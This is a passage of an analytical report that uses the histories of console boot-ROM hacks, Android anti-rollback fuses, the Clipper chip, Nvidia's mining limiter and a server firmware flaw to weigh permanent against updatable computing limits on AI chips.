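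| Console | First sold | Publicly opened | Years held | Where the weakness was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2, launch security chip | 2000 | September 2026 | 26, for the chip's code only | Apparently fixed |
| Xbox One, 2013 model | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12.3 | Fixed |
| Xbox One X | November 2017 | Unaffected by the March 2026 attack | At least 8.3 | No known boot ROM flaw |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | September 2026, on nearly all firmware | 5.9, and less for older firmware | Updatable |
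| Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 | 1.4 | Updatable |

The fixed parts in the table lasted longer than the updatable ones, but this does not show that permanent code is harder to break. The boot ROM is tiny and does little, while a console's operating system is large, handles games and web pages, and gives an attacker many more places to look for mistakes. Hackers also tend to try the easier target first. The original Switch, whose fixed code had a serious mistake, lasted only 1.1 years.

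Survival times also leave out unannounced breaks. According to 3mdeb, Chen described a group that had bought several Xbox consoles, taken their chips apart layer by layer and defeated the protections. If that account is right, twelve years was only the time until the first public break of the Xbox One, and well-equipped people had succeeded much earlier.

### Whether permanence worked for the Xbox One

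The Xbox One's lock was a success by Microsoft's own standard. Commenters in crtasm's thread noted that the company stopped making the console in 2020, so the boot ROM held for more than five years after production ended. TechSpot judged that the practical threat to Microsoft was limited because newer machines had largely replaced the Xbox One. Pure Xbox describes the attack as very difficult and says it requires several hardware modifications, which would put off most people who only wanted free games.

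Microsoft's console held as long as it did partly because its boot ROM was permanent, so nobody could install a weaker one after the console shipped. It also helped that the boot code was small and that Microsoft could repair the software running on top of it. If the operating system had been permanent too, the 2024 flaw would have left it vulnerable from then on.

Weak demand for a hack may also have mattered. Microsoft offered an official Developer Mode, which let owners run their own apps, including emulators for old games. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* says that parts of the community therefore saw hacking the console as unnecessary. A lock will attract fewer attackers if it leaves people a legitimate way to do most of what they want. An AI computing limit could do this to some extent, for example by allowing large jobs under supervision, but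 that could not satisfy an operator who wanted to avoid supervision.

The twelve-year figure is also less reassuring for AI because the Xbox One's designers only had to deter people who might save $600 by hacking it. A company or government that wanted to run a forbidden training job could gain far more, and could pay for the laboratory attacks that Microsoft chose not to defend against. Finding a physical attack is expensive but only has to be done once, so the cost could be spread over many devices. TechSpot reports speculation that developers could turn Gaasedelen's method into a modchip, after which the price per device might be quite low.

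A chip's commercial life is also a poor measure of how long its lock needs to hold. When the Xbox One's lock was broken, Microsoft had little left to lose because most of its customers had moved on. Old AI chips are less attractive than new ones, but they can still do the same arithmetic, and an operator can use many of them together. If training becomes more efficient, a limit on an old chip could even matter more after ten years than on the day of sale.

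### Whether AI shortens the search

The Switch 2 is the best evidence that AI tools have made consoles easier to open. In *jailbreaking the switch 2*, Hajhamid (2026) describes connecting Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the console so that it could work there by itself. Hajhamid reports that Codex did not reach the goal set for it and that the jailbreak took about two weeks of substantial effort. Codex did much better at modifying a game once the console was open, and that modification took a day.

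Two weeks is a short time to open a current console, but there is no record of how long Hajhamid would have needed without Codex. The Switch 2 lasted slightly longer than the first Switch, which several groups opened in 2018 without tools of this kind. The two consoles had different flaws, so the comparison is rough, but survival times alone show no speed-up from such tools.

It is also hard to tell why the PlayStation 5 fared so badly in the autumn. *Sony Patches PS5 Again* (Harper, 2026) observed that hackers were breaking into new firmware almost as fast as Sony could release it. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes a wave of AI-assisted modding across the games industry, but attributes the interest in the PlayStation 5 to Sony's plan to stop making discs for new games by 2028. The approaching release of *Grand Theft Auto 6* gave pirates another reason to target the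 console. More people trying harder would shorten survival times even if their tools had not improved.

For boot ROMs there is even less to go on. Gaasedelen had to build instruments to observe the Xbox One's chip, and DiscoStarslayer's project took four years. AI can speed up the analysis in such work more easily than the soldering. If P is the number of years an attack spends on physical work that AI cannot speed up, S is the number of years of everything else, and AI makes the latter k times faster, then

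time to break = P + S/k

An attack that would take twelve years, half of it physical work and half analysis, would take 6 + 6/10 = 6.6 years if AI made the analysis ten times faster. If only one of the twelve years were physical work, it would take 1 + 11/10 = 2.1 years. Nobody has published how the time divided for the Xbox One, and much of its twelve years may have passed with hardly anyone working on the boot ROM. The physical share may also shrink, since Hajhamid's equipment already let an agent press the console's buttons, watch its screen and restart it after a crash.

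A permanent rule made today will therefore probably not hold for as long as past consoles did, although the console record doesn't show how much sooner it would fail. Makers can also use AI, which has already found a serious flaw in server firmware. But the maker of a boot ROM can fix a flaw only before the chip goes to the factory, while attackers can use every better tool that appears during the chip's life. Physical defences may stay effective for longer. According to a commenter in crtasm's thread, the Switch 2 runs some of its start-up code on paired processors, which makes it easier to detect a fault in one of them. An attacker with a better AI model would still have to get past that circuit.

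## Fuses that stop a device returning to older software

Phone and console makers fix most flaws with updates, but an update offers little protection if an attacker can reinstall the old software. The maker signed the old version before anyone knew about the flaw, so it still passes the signature check.

The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot*, part of Google's guidance for phone makers, describes how an attacker with temporary control of an up-to-date phone could install an older, weaker version of Android, then use its flaws to take control permanently and even turn off updates. Anti-rollback defends against this by making a device refuse software older than a recorded minimum version. XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie* reported that Google made it compulsory for phones launching with Android 9.

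### How the counter works

The maker puts a security number in each release and signs it together with the rest of the software. The device keeps its own record of the lowest number it will accept. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* gives the rule for starting a release:

rollback_index[n] ≥ stored_rollback_index[n] for all n

The left side is the number in the software, the right side is the device's record, and n identifies each part of the system that has its own number. A phone with records of 42 and 101 would start software numbered 43 and 103. It would not start software numbered 43 and 100, because the second part is too old.

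These security numbers are separate from the version names that users see. A maker can keep the same number for many releases, then raise it to block older software that has a flaw the new release fixes.

The record can also be kept outside fuses. Android's design requires only storage that reveals tampering, and *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, from the documentation of the open-source bootloader U-Boot, describes keeping the numbers in a protected area of memory that the device can rewrite. When an owner unlocks the phone to install other software, Android's design requires the phone to erase the user's data and set the stored numbers back to zero. Numbers recorded in fuses can't be reset, as Copperhead, which develops a security-focused version of Android, points out.

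Suppose a device has eight fuses and three are blown, so version 3 is the oldest software it can run. For simplicity, each new version raises this minimum by one.

| Event | Fuses (1 = blown) | Oldest version the device accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 11100000 | 3 |
| Owner installs version 4 | 11110000 | 4 |
| Owner installs version 5 | 11111000 | 5 |
| Owner installs version 8 | 11111111 | 8, permanently |

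If version 4 turns out to drain the battery, the owner cannot return to version 3 and has to wait for version 5. The maker could produce version 5 quickly by taking version 3, repairing its security flaw and giving it the new number. Only the maker can do this, because the new number needs the maker's signature.

After eight increases from zero, the counter is full. The device can still install updates, but the minimum stays at 8. If the maker later finds a flaw in a release numbered 8, it can issue a repaired one but cannot stop anybody from reinstalling the flawed one. Eight fuses would last eight months if the maker blew one every month, or eight years if it blew one a year. More fuses would help, but the maker has to choose the number before the chip is made.

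Makers may also raise the number too rarely. Copperhead considers their reluctance to do so the main weakness of the scheme in the earliest stages of start-up, and suggests that they want to keep testing old releases on their devices.

### Waiting before blowing the fuse

If a phone blew the fuse as soon as it received version 4, and version 4 then failed to start, the phone would have no software it could run. Android's design avoids this on phones that have two slots, each holding a complete copy of the system. The phone installs the update in the spare slot and goes back to the old copy if the update fails to start. It raises the minimum version only after the new version has started successfully, for example at the next restart.

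This precaution catches updates that fail to start, but not faults that appear after a week of use. A staged release can catch more of those. The maker first issues version 4 to a small group of users, without raising the minimum version, and widens the group if nothing goes wrong. A later update blows the fuse that raises the minimum.

In May 2026, the Chinese phone maker OnePlus paused two updates partway through their release because of abnormal restarts and trouble starting up, according to Android Authority's *Wondering where your OxygenOS update is?* (2026). Two days later, according to Android Authority's *OnePlus ends update pause, says you can use your device with confidence* (2026), OnePlus traced the problem to a version it had not sent to the public and resumed the release. If the fault had been in the public version, customers who had already updated would have wanted a way to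 return to the older software.

However, an attacker can still reinstall version 3 until the fuse blows, so a one-month trial leaves the old flaw usable for an extra month. A maker might reasonably skip the trial if criminals were already exploiting the flaw.

### The OnePlus updates of January 2026

On 19 January 2026, Android Authority's *New OnePlus updates can permanently lock your phone's software future* reported that recent updates to ColorOS, the version of Android on OnePlus phones in China, blew a fuse and permanently blocked older software. The report relied on the website DroidWin, which credited a member of the XDA developers' forum. Undoing the change required replacing the phone's motherboard.

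The first reports were partly wrong about which phones had the block. DroidWin's *How to Check Anti RollBack Index of OnePlus Device & Firmware* later listed the security numbers found in the update files, as of 2 February. The number is 1 if an update raises the minimum and 0 if it does not.

| Phone | ColorOS version in the first reports | Security number on 2 February |
|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 13 | 16.0.3.501 | 1 |
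| OnePlus 13T | 16.0.3.501 | Not listed |
| OnePlus 15 | 16.0.3.503 | 0 |
| OnePlus Ace 5 and Ace 5 Pro | 16.0.3.500 | Not listed |
| OnePlus 12 | None, but thought to be next | 1 |

The OnePlus 15 therefore seems not to have had the block, at least in the files DroidWin lists. The number was 1 for the OnePlus 12 and 13 in China, India, Europe and the rest of the world, so the change also reached OxygenOS, the company's software for phones outside China.

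Some owners who tried to return to older software, or to install an independent version of Android, were left with phones that would not start. Android Central's *OnePlus will brick your phone if you rollback* mentions a OnePlus 13 owner who had to get a new motherboard. 9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software* quotes a warning from the forum that the unofficial tools people had used to revive dead phones would no longer work. The early coverage relied heavily on the same forum thread and on DroidWin, and it gives no count of disabled phones.

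OnePlus responded about a week after the first report, in a statement printed in Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026). It said it had "temporarily paused" downgrades to strengthen security and would restore them in its next routine update. Until then, customers who wanted older software could contact its after-sales service. The company confirmed that the statement also covered OxygenOS. The statement referred to versions beginning 16.0.2.50, which may be an error, since the other reports concern 16.0.3.50.

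Sattelberg pointed out in *OnePlus says its anti-rollback measures are only temporary, downgrades returning soon* that OnePlus had not explained what prompted the measure. According to one unconfirmed claim, it closed a flaw that let thieves wipe stolen phones and sell them as working ones. DroidWin asked in *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!* why a real security measure would be temporary.

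### Whether OnePlus restored downgrades

DroidWin reported that OnePlus had removed its official downgrade files for the OnePlus 12 and 13, then gradually started to release files for downgrading from OxygenOS 16.

But the security number did not go back down. An owner found that a OnePlus 13 update with April 2026 security fixes still had the number 1, according to *Oneplus 13 OP13 Anti Rollback Level (ARB=1)?*, a discussion on the forum of the independent Android system /e/OS. A user reported the same for a later update in *Oneplus 13 mit ARB = 1*, on the forum of iodéOS, another independent system.

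The block on downgrades can be temporary even though the fuse is permanent, because the fuse only sets the minimum number that software must have. OnePlus could renumber an older version of Android as 1 and sign it again, and phones with a blown fuse would accept it. The new files might instead have been for phones whose fuse was still intact. The company's statement did not mention fuses or explain how it would restore downgrades. Either way, a phone with a blown fuse can run older software only if OnePlus reissues it, because the original copies are numbered 0.

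### Google's Android 13 update for the Pixel 6

Google had blocked a return to older software in a similar way in August 2022. Android Authority (2022) reported on the day Android 13 came out that owners of a Pixel 6, 6 Pro or 6a who installed it could not go back to Android 12. Google's download page had a warning but no explanation, which Android Police found in Google's installation tool. The old bootloader had a security flaw, and the new minimum version stopped phones from returning to it.

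Two weeks later, Google gave developers a way to run Android 12 again. Google's *Developer Support images for Pixel* offers versions of Android 12 for the Pixel 6 and 6 Pro with the repaired bootloader and the higher number. OnePlus could have used the same method. Google intended these versions only for developing and testing apps, and phones running them do not get the usual security updates.

Google later raised the minimum for the Pixel 6 and 8 families in May 2025, and 9to5Google's *Pixel 10’s May 2026 update prevents you from installing older Android versions* (2026) reported that it did the same for most of the Pixel 10 family a year later.

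After these updates, a phone may be unable to start from its spare slot, which is meant to rescue it from a bad update. According to Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices*, the spare slot still holds the old bootloader, which is below the new minimum version, so the phone won't run it. If the owner then installs a faulty version by hand, the phone falls back to the spare slot and cannot start. Google tells people who install software by hand to load the update a second time, so that both slots hold a bootloader the phone can run.

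Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* (2026) reported complaints that some phones with this problem needed recovery tools that only Google had. 9to5Google expected that the average customer wouldn't notice the change, because few people go back to older software.

### What anti-rollback gains

Anti-rollback keeps a repair in place even when an attacker has the device. This would matter more for an AI chip than for a phone, because the chip's own operator might want the old flaw back. Suppose version 3 of the capped chip's firmware fails to count some operations and version 4 corrects this. Without a recorded minimum version, the chip would still accept any firmware its maker had ever signed, so an operator could reinstall version 3 and exceed the limit.

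Anti-rollback does not stop an operator from skipping version 4, as some PlayStation 5 owners skip updates. Fear of the fuse can also discourage other people from updating. Android Authority and DroidWin both advised OnePlus owners who liked to modify their phones to avoid the January updates, and DroidWin acknowledged that doing so for long would leave them less secure.

A minimum version also doesn't help with flaws in the current software. Jungco (2026), in *OnePlus Flaws Let Malicious Apps Gain Root Access*, reported in September that two unpatched flaws in OxygenOS could let an installed app take full control of a phone. Owners of affected phones needed a new version from OnePlus, and the fuse could only stop them from installing an older one.

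### What owners lose

An Android Authority opinion piece described the ability to downgrade as a safety net for owners when an update drains the battery, works badly with other software or removes a feature they liked. Without it, they have to wait for the maker to fix the problem, which may not happen soon or at all. In July, Wang (2026) reported in *Are OnePlus Phones Still Safe To Use?* that OnePlus planned to leave the US market but keep supporting existing phones. If a company in that position broke its promise, its customers would be stuck with the last version they installed.

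DroidWin also warned that almost all independent systems for the OnePlus 13 and Ace 5 predated the change and would disable an updated phone. Some projects adapted within months. A user of the /e/OS forum found that version 3.6 already had the number 1, and later installed version 3.7.1 on an updated OnePlus 13. An iodéOS forum member likewise advised that its current version matched the new minimum. Projects that volunteers still maintain can therefore recover, though they may have to adapt again each time the minimum rises, while abandoned projects remain unusable on updated phones.

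OnePlus later added other obstacles to installing independent software. IT之家's *一加调整深度测试 Bootloader 解锁申请条件* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reported that on ColorOS 16 and later, unlocking a phone would require an account at least 60 days old and a face check, with a limit of four devices per person a year. Owners may dislike these conditions as much as the fuses, but OnePlus can withdraw them at any time.

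Owners also had little control over the fuse. Android's official design requires them to confirm in person before they unlock a phone, but it lets the bootloader raise the minimum software version without their confirmation. 9to5Google noted that Google had announced the Pixel 6 change, whereas OnePlus had not commented publicly when phones started to fail. By March 2026, an unofficial app described in *OnePlus ARB Checker* (Bartixxx, 2026) warned owners before they installed an update that would raise the minimum version.

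### A working fuse and a disputed decision

Nothing in the OnePlus reports suggests that the fuses malfunctioned. danielspringer.at's *Firmware portal*, a hobbyist archive of phone software, lists the possible combinations and says that installing software numbered 0 on a phone with a minimum of 1 is expected to leave the phone dead. The boot ROM flaws in iPhones and the Switch, by contrast, let those devices do things their designers had tried to prevent. A OnePlus phone that refused old software was doing what anti-rollback is meant to do, so testing the fuse would not have shown whether the company should have blown it.

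The outcome was severe partly because of the phone's design, though. Android's guidance is that a phone with no acceptable system should enter a repair mode and tell the user what has happened. Leaving the owner needing a new motherboard is much harsher than offering to install newer software, and no better at keeping out the old flaw.

Google and OnePlus both blocked older software, but Google warned owners beforehand, identified a flaw and gave developers a way to return to it. OnePlus may have had an equally good reason, but its customers could not judge that because its statement mentioned security only in general terms.

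On the capped chip, a similar dispute could arise over the ceiling. If the maker issued firmware with a much lower ceiling and blew a fuse at the same time, operators could not return to the previous limit, even if the new one halted ordinary scientific work. Only the maker could restore the old ceiling, by issuing a later version. Signing an update that blows a fuse therefore gives the signer more power than signing an ordinary update, so it would make sense to require wider approval and a trial period before releasing one.

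## Two attempts to put a usage rule in a chip

The locks on phones and consoles control which software a device will run, whereas a computing limit on an AI chip would control what people do with the chip. Two earlier products had similar usage rules. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but required users to leave the authorities a way to decrypt them. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. The government put its rule in tamper-resistant hardware, while Nvidia relied heavily on software it could update.

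### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on ordinary telephones. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government worried criminals would use it to avoid wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, hurriedly planned an alternative, the Clipper chip. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. To encourage other companies to use Clipper, the government let them export products containing it freely, while other strong encryption required a special export licence.

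The design relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user holds a copy of a key. Each Clipper chip had its own permanent unit key, and two agencies each held one share of it. The chips encrypted every call with a new session key. At the start of a call, each chip sent the other an access field containing its serial number and a copy of the session key encrypted with its unit key.

Investigators who wanted to listen in would intercept the call, read the serial number from the access field and ask both agencies for their shares. They would then combine the two:

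unit key = share A ⊕ share B

The symbol ⊕ compares the shares bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 0110 ⊕ 1010 = 1100. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, so neither agency could decrypt a call without the other's share. The unit key decrypted the session key, which decrypted the call.

To enforce the rule, the receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it had a valid access field.

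### A weak check and a disputed rule

In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could use the chip's strong encryption while sending an access field that was useless to investigators. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not confirm that the field held the real session key. It could only check that the field looked consistent, and this check was too weak to catch a fake.

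NIST pointed out in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the weakness did not expose anybody's calls to eavesdroppers. It also quoted Blaze's estimate that the method could take 28 minutes, far too long for setting up a phone call. According to NIST, government researchers had known that a determined user could defeat the access feature and had accepted this as a trade-off. If so, the weakness was partly a design choice, not just an implementation flaw. Blaze considered the barrier very low even for 1993.

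NIST had approved the design two months before Blaze wrote the paper. It was proposed on 30 July 1993 and approved on 9 February 1994 (NIST, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)*, 1994). Outsiders had little chance to find the problem earlier because the encryption algorithm and the method for creating access fields were classified (NIST, *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)*, 1994). The check was part of the chip, so strengthening it would presumably have required new chips.

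Most objections to Clipper would have applied even if the check had been perfect. Critics asked why criminals would choose a system the government had said it could decrypt, and how anyone would protect the database of keys. They also saw no reason to trust a secret NSA algorithm. *NIST Comment Deadline* (1993), a notice sent to a mailing list, objected that the term "legal authorization" was vague enough to allow access without a court warrant. It also predicted that foreign customers would avoid products whose keys the US government held.

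NIST's defence of the chip supported the first of these criticisms. The agency said people who wanted to avoid lawful access would probably use another device or encrypt their calls twice, both of which were easier than Blaze's method. The scheme was voluntary, so the government could not stop them.

AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the system, and Clipper was defunct by 1996. Blaze thinks the 1994 paper may have hastened its end, but that key escrow would probably have failed anyway. The key database was an attractive target for thieves, and Clipper required special hardware while software could increasingly encrypt messages at almost no extra cost. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed its export rules and given up on key escrow. NIST formally withdrew the standard on 19 October 2015.

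The rule may also have depended on a mistaken forecast by law enforcement that widespread encryption would help criminals hide. Blaze cites the latest official figures available in 2011, which listed 3,194 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in six, and it never prevented them from obtaining the evidence. The figures leave out any wiretaps that investigators did not attempt because they expected encryption, but they are hard to reconcile with the forecast.

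### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by mining, which meant having computers repeat a calculation an enormous number of times. Graphics cards did this well, and by early 2021 miners were buying so many that gamers struggled to find one. Nvidia announced its response on 18 February in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). The driver (the software that operates the card) for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half.

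Nvidia introduced a separate line of processors for miners on the same day, so the limit also helped it sell different products to gamers and miners. One reader of the technology site AnandTech suspected that this was the main purpose, because miners couldn't then flood the market with used gaming cards if prices crashed. Sophos reported that some owners thought the limit was unfair to people who used the same card for games and mining.

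Nvidia had described the protection as a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*. The card went on sale on 25 February. Less than three weeks later, Smith's (2021) *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported that Nvidia had released a developer driver that lifted the limit in some configurations. Nvidia removed the driver from its site and said it had included internal code by mistake.

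But people had already downloaded the driver. It had Nvidia's genuine signature and no expiry date, so the cards would keep accepting it. Before this release, owners could not avoid the limit by installing an older driver, because every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had enforced it.

Nvidia could protect only new cards. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) reported that cards shipped from mid-May would not work with the faulty driver. Smith guessed that Nvidia had blown a fuse or two to set a minimum version, as in anti-rollback schemes on phones. Nvidia could issue a better driver for the cards it had already sold but could not make miners install it, so being able to update the rule did not make every mistake reversible.

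Outsiders then gradually weakened the limit. The table includes results that NiceHash, a mining software company, announced for its own program. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) and Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported these results.

| Date | Event | Share of full Ethereum mining speed |
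|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases the wrong driver | Up to 100% on the RTX 3060 |
| May 2021 | New RTX 3060 cards refuse that driver | About 50% on new cards |
| August 2021 | NiceHash partly defeats the limit | 70% |
| May 2022 | NiceHash defeats most of what remained | 100% on most limited cards, 90% on two models |
| October 2022 | Nvidia removes the limit | 100% |

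In early 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ tried to extort Nvidia into removing the limit. It said it had stolen a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including the limit's algorithm. TechSpot's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* reported that Lapsus$ threatened to publish the algorithm unless Nvidia issued an update lifting the limit. Nvidia said it expected no disruption to its business, according to Forkast, and the limit stayed in place for several more months. If Nvidia had been unable to change the limit, Lapsus$ could not have demanded its removal. But the stolen algorithm might then have been worth more, because Nvidia could not have responded to a leak by changing the limit on cards already sold.

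### How the mining rule became obsolete

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. Mining other currencies was not profitable enough to replace it, so miners had little reason to buy graphics cards and the limit no longer had a purpose.

Nvidia removed the limiter about a month later. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the new driver's release notes did not mention the change, and suggested that Nvidia wanted to clear unsold stock. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) found this implausible because few miners were left to buy the cards.

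PC Gamer tested the change by mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency that uses nearly the same calculation as Ethereum. An RTX 3080 Ti sped up from 75 million to over 103 million attempts per second. The old driver had therefore cut the speed by only about 27%, perhaps because the mining program already bypassed part of the limit. An owner quoted by TechPowerUp reported that the speed had doubled.

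Nvidia wrote the rule for one calculation, so it never exactly matched the company's purpose. It slowed mining of Ethereum Classic, which was too small to cause a shortage of cards, but not mining of currencies that used different calculations. A rule that identifies dangerous AI training by the details of today's methods could likewise miss a new method and keep slowing harmless programs that resemble the old one.

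### If each rule had been as permanent as the other

If Nvidia had built the whole mining limit into its chips, no driver could have lifted it by accident in March 2021. But NiceHash might still have found a way to disguise mining, and then Nvidia could have improved detection only in new chips.

After September 2022, the permanent limit would have served no purpose, but it would have cost most owners very little. PC Gamer calculated that even a card mining Ethereum Classic at full speed would come nowhere near making a profit. The larger risk would have been that a useful program written later resembled Ethereum mining and ran at half speed on every affected card. Wuebbling gave a reason to take that risk seriously by saying in the announcement that users were "constantly discovering new applications" for Nvidia's chips.

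An obsolete rule does more harm when the activity it restricts is still valuable. A permanent ceiling on the capped chip would therefore probably do more harm than a permanent limit on Ethereum mining. Ethereum mining ended, but people will presumably still want to run large AI jobs after a particular ceiling has become outdated.

If Clipper had been as easy to update as Nvidia's driver, the government could have issued a stronger check after Blaze's discovery, but users who wanted to avoid wiretaps would have had no reason to install it. An update would have helped more when the government abandoned key escrow, because it could have turned the remaining devices into ordinary encrypted telephones. Without one, they would have kept sending access fields, and anyone who obtained the government's keys could have decrypted calls.

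This mattered little because so few people used Clipper. If the government had required the chip in every telephone, it would have had to replace them all to change its mind. But people might have distrusted an updatable Clipper even more, since whoever signed the updates could have weakened the encryption on private telephones.

Neither updating the chips nor making them permanent would have settled whether the government should hold the keys at all, because the objections to that would have been just as strong if every chip had worked perfectly.

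### Nvidia's use of Clipper against kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia cited Clipper to argue against giving AI chips kill switches, which are built-in controls that let somebody disable a chip remotely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber, the company's chief security officer, wrote that a hardwired kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Reber argued that Clipper had fundamental flaws, gave attackers a central target and undermined users' confidence.

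Nvidia had commercial reasons to take this position. Customers who suspect a hidden control may buy from somebody else, and restrictions on where chips can go may also reduce sales. Nvidia was under pressure from both the US and China at the time. The US government was considering ways to track chips to prevent smuggling. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that a Chinese regulator had demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for Chinese data centres. Nvidia denied that the backdoor existed. It would have had reason to oppose such controls even if they were safe, though that doesn't make Reber's argument wrong.

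Clipper's history supports some parts of the argument better than others. The key database was a central target, as Blaze agrees, and a kill switch would have a similar weakness if one stolen key could disable thousands of chips. Critics also predicted in 1993 that foreign buyers would distrust the product, much as China came to distrust the H20. There is weaker support for Reber's claim that Clipper's flaws could let malicious parties tamper with the software, because the weakness Blaze published let users escape surveillance but did not let an attacker read or alter their calls.

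The comparison with Clipper also depends on the kind of control. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, defends a US bill that would require companies to verify where advanced AI chips are. The group, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks could run in software, would not read any of the chip's data and could not disable the chip. If they work as described, they have little in common with Clipper. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise treats Clipper as one bad example among many possible designs, and Apple's Secure Enclave as a good one.

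If the capped chip's ceiling were permanent, there would be no central control to steal or abuse, but any flaw in the ceiling would also be permanent. A remote kill switch lets its controller turn the chip back on after a mistake, but putting so much power in one place invites theft and abuse.

Nvidia's own mining limit also complicates its position. Reber accepted optional software features that the user controls, but owners could not officially turn the limit off. It was much milder than a kill switch, since it slowed one activity and Nvidia announced it in advance. Still, Nvidia had been willing to restrict what customers did with their cards when that suited its business.

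Clipper's commercial failure is weaker evidence about compulsory rules for AI chips. People who disliked Clipper could use other encryption, some of it free. A company that trains large AI models needs thousands of advanced chips from a few suppliers, so it might have to accept a rule it disliked if every supplier had to include it. Such a rule could last much longer than Clipper did, even if it were just as mistaken.

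## How firmware that can be updated compares

The usual alternative to a permanent rule is one its maker can correct. But a correction protects a machine only after someone finds the error, writes a fix and installs it. A flaw in server start-up code that became public in October 2026 shows how long this can take.

### The EDK II flaw

When a server or PC starts, it first runs firmware that prepares the hardware and loads the operating system. On most machines this firmware follows the UEFI standard, and most makers build it from EDK II, open-source code that the TianoCore project maintains. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), which quotes an Ars Technica report, names AMI, Insyde and Phoenix as firmware suppliers that use EDK II extensively. Microsoft's own version of EDK II also contained the code-execution flaw.

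The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is a memory error in the part of EDK II that lets a machine load its operating system over a network, as companies often do when setting up many servers. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker who could reach a machine during this process might run code on it without a password. In a laboratory, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system while secure boot was on. TianoCore rated the flaw's severity at 9.5 out of 10.

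Not every machine that contains the code is at risk. The attack works only on machines that start over a network, so typical home users have little to worry about (Harper, 2026, *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*). Nobody knew how many servers were affected, according to Claessens (2026, *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*). As of 2 December, ThreatRoundup knew of no real attacks that used the flaw (*Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug*, 2026).

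Google and Anthropic traced the original mistake to April 2008, which makes the flaw 18 years old, and later reports gave that age. Early reports put it at 16 because they counted from November 2010, when programmers carried the faulty code into a newer part of EDK II.

*Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that maintainers revised the code four times in that time, and that neither security auditors nor automated tests caught the mistake. *PixieFail Bugs in UEFI Open Source Implementation Threaten Computers* (Burt, 2024) describes nine other flaws that the security firm Quarkslab found in the same package. Anyone could propose a correction to the package, but it had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023, so nobody had the job of looking for mistakes in it. In February 2026, TianoCore ranked it as the most urgent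 of its unmaintained packages.

Google found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on its Gemini models. Anthropic found it independently in early September, using an unreleased model and only the code. The flaw had gone unreported for 18 years before two companies found it within about four months, so others with similar tools might have found it too.

### From discovery to a corrected server

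A fix to EDK II has to pass through several organisations before it reaches any server. The table combines dates from The Hacker News and AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026).

| Step | Who acts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The error enters the code | EDK II's programmers | April 2008 |
| Discovery | Google, then Anthropic | May and early September 2026 |
| Correction of the shared source code | TianoCore | 15 October 2026 |
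| Public advisory | TianoCore | 22 October 2026 |
| Corrected firmware for each model | Each server maker | 11 to 13 November for the versions Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) lists; other makers' versions were still arriving in December |
| Installation | Each owner | Whenever the owner chooses |

About 97% of the time between the mistake and HPE's corrected firmware passed before Google found the flaw. Being able to update the code did not shorten that period. It helped only afterwards, when HPE could offer a repair within about six months of the discovery.

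Some of the delay after May was deliberate, because Google and Anthropic had arranged to keep the flaw secret until January 2027. But AMI published a description and a fix in September, and TianoCore issued its advisory after the discoverers noticed this. Ars Technica warned that skilled attackers could easily work out from the fix how to exploit the flaw. Publishing a fix therefore increases the risk for every machine that does not have it yet.

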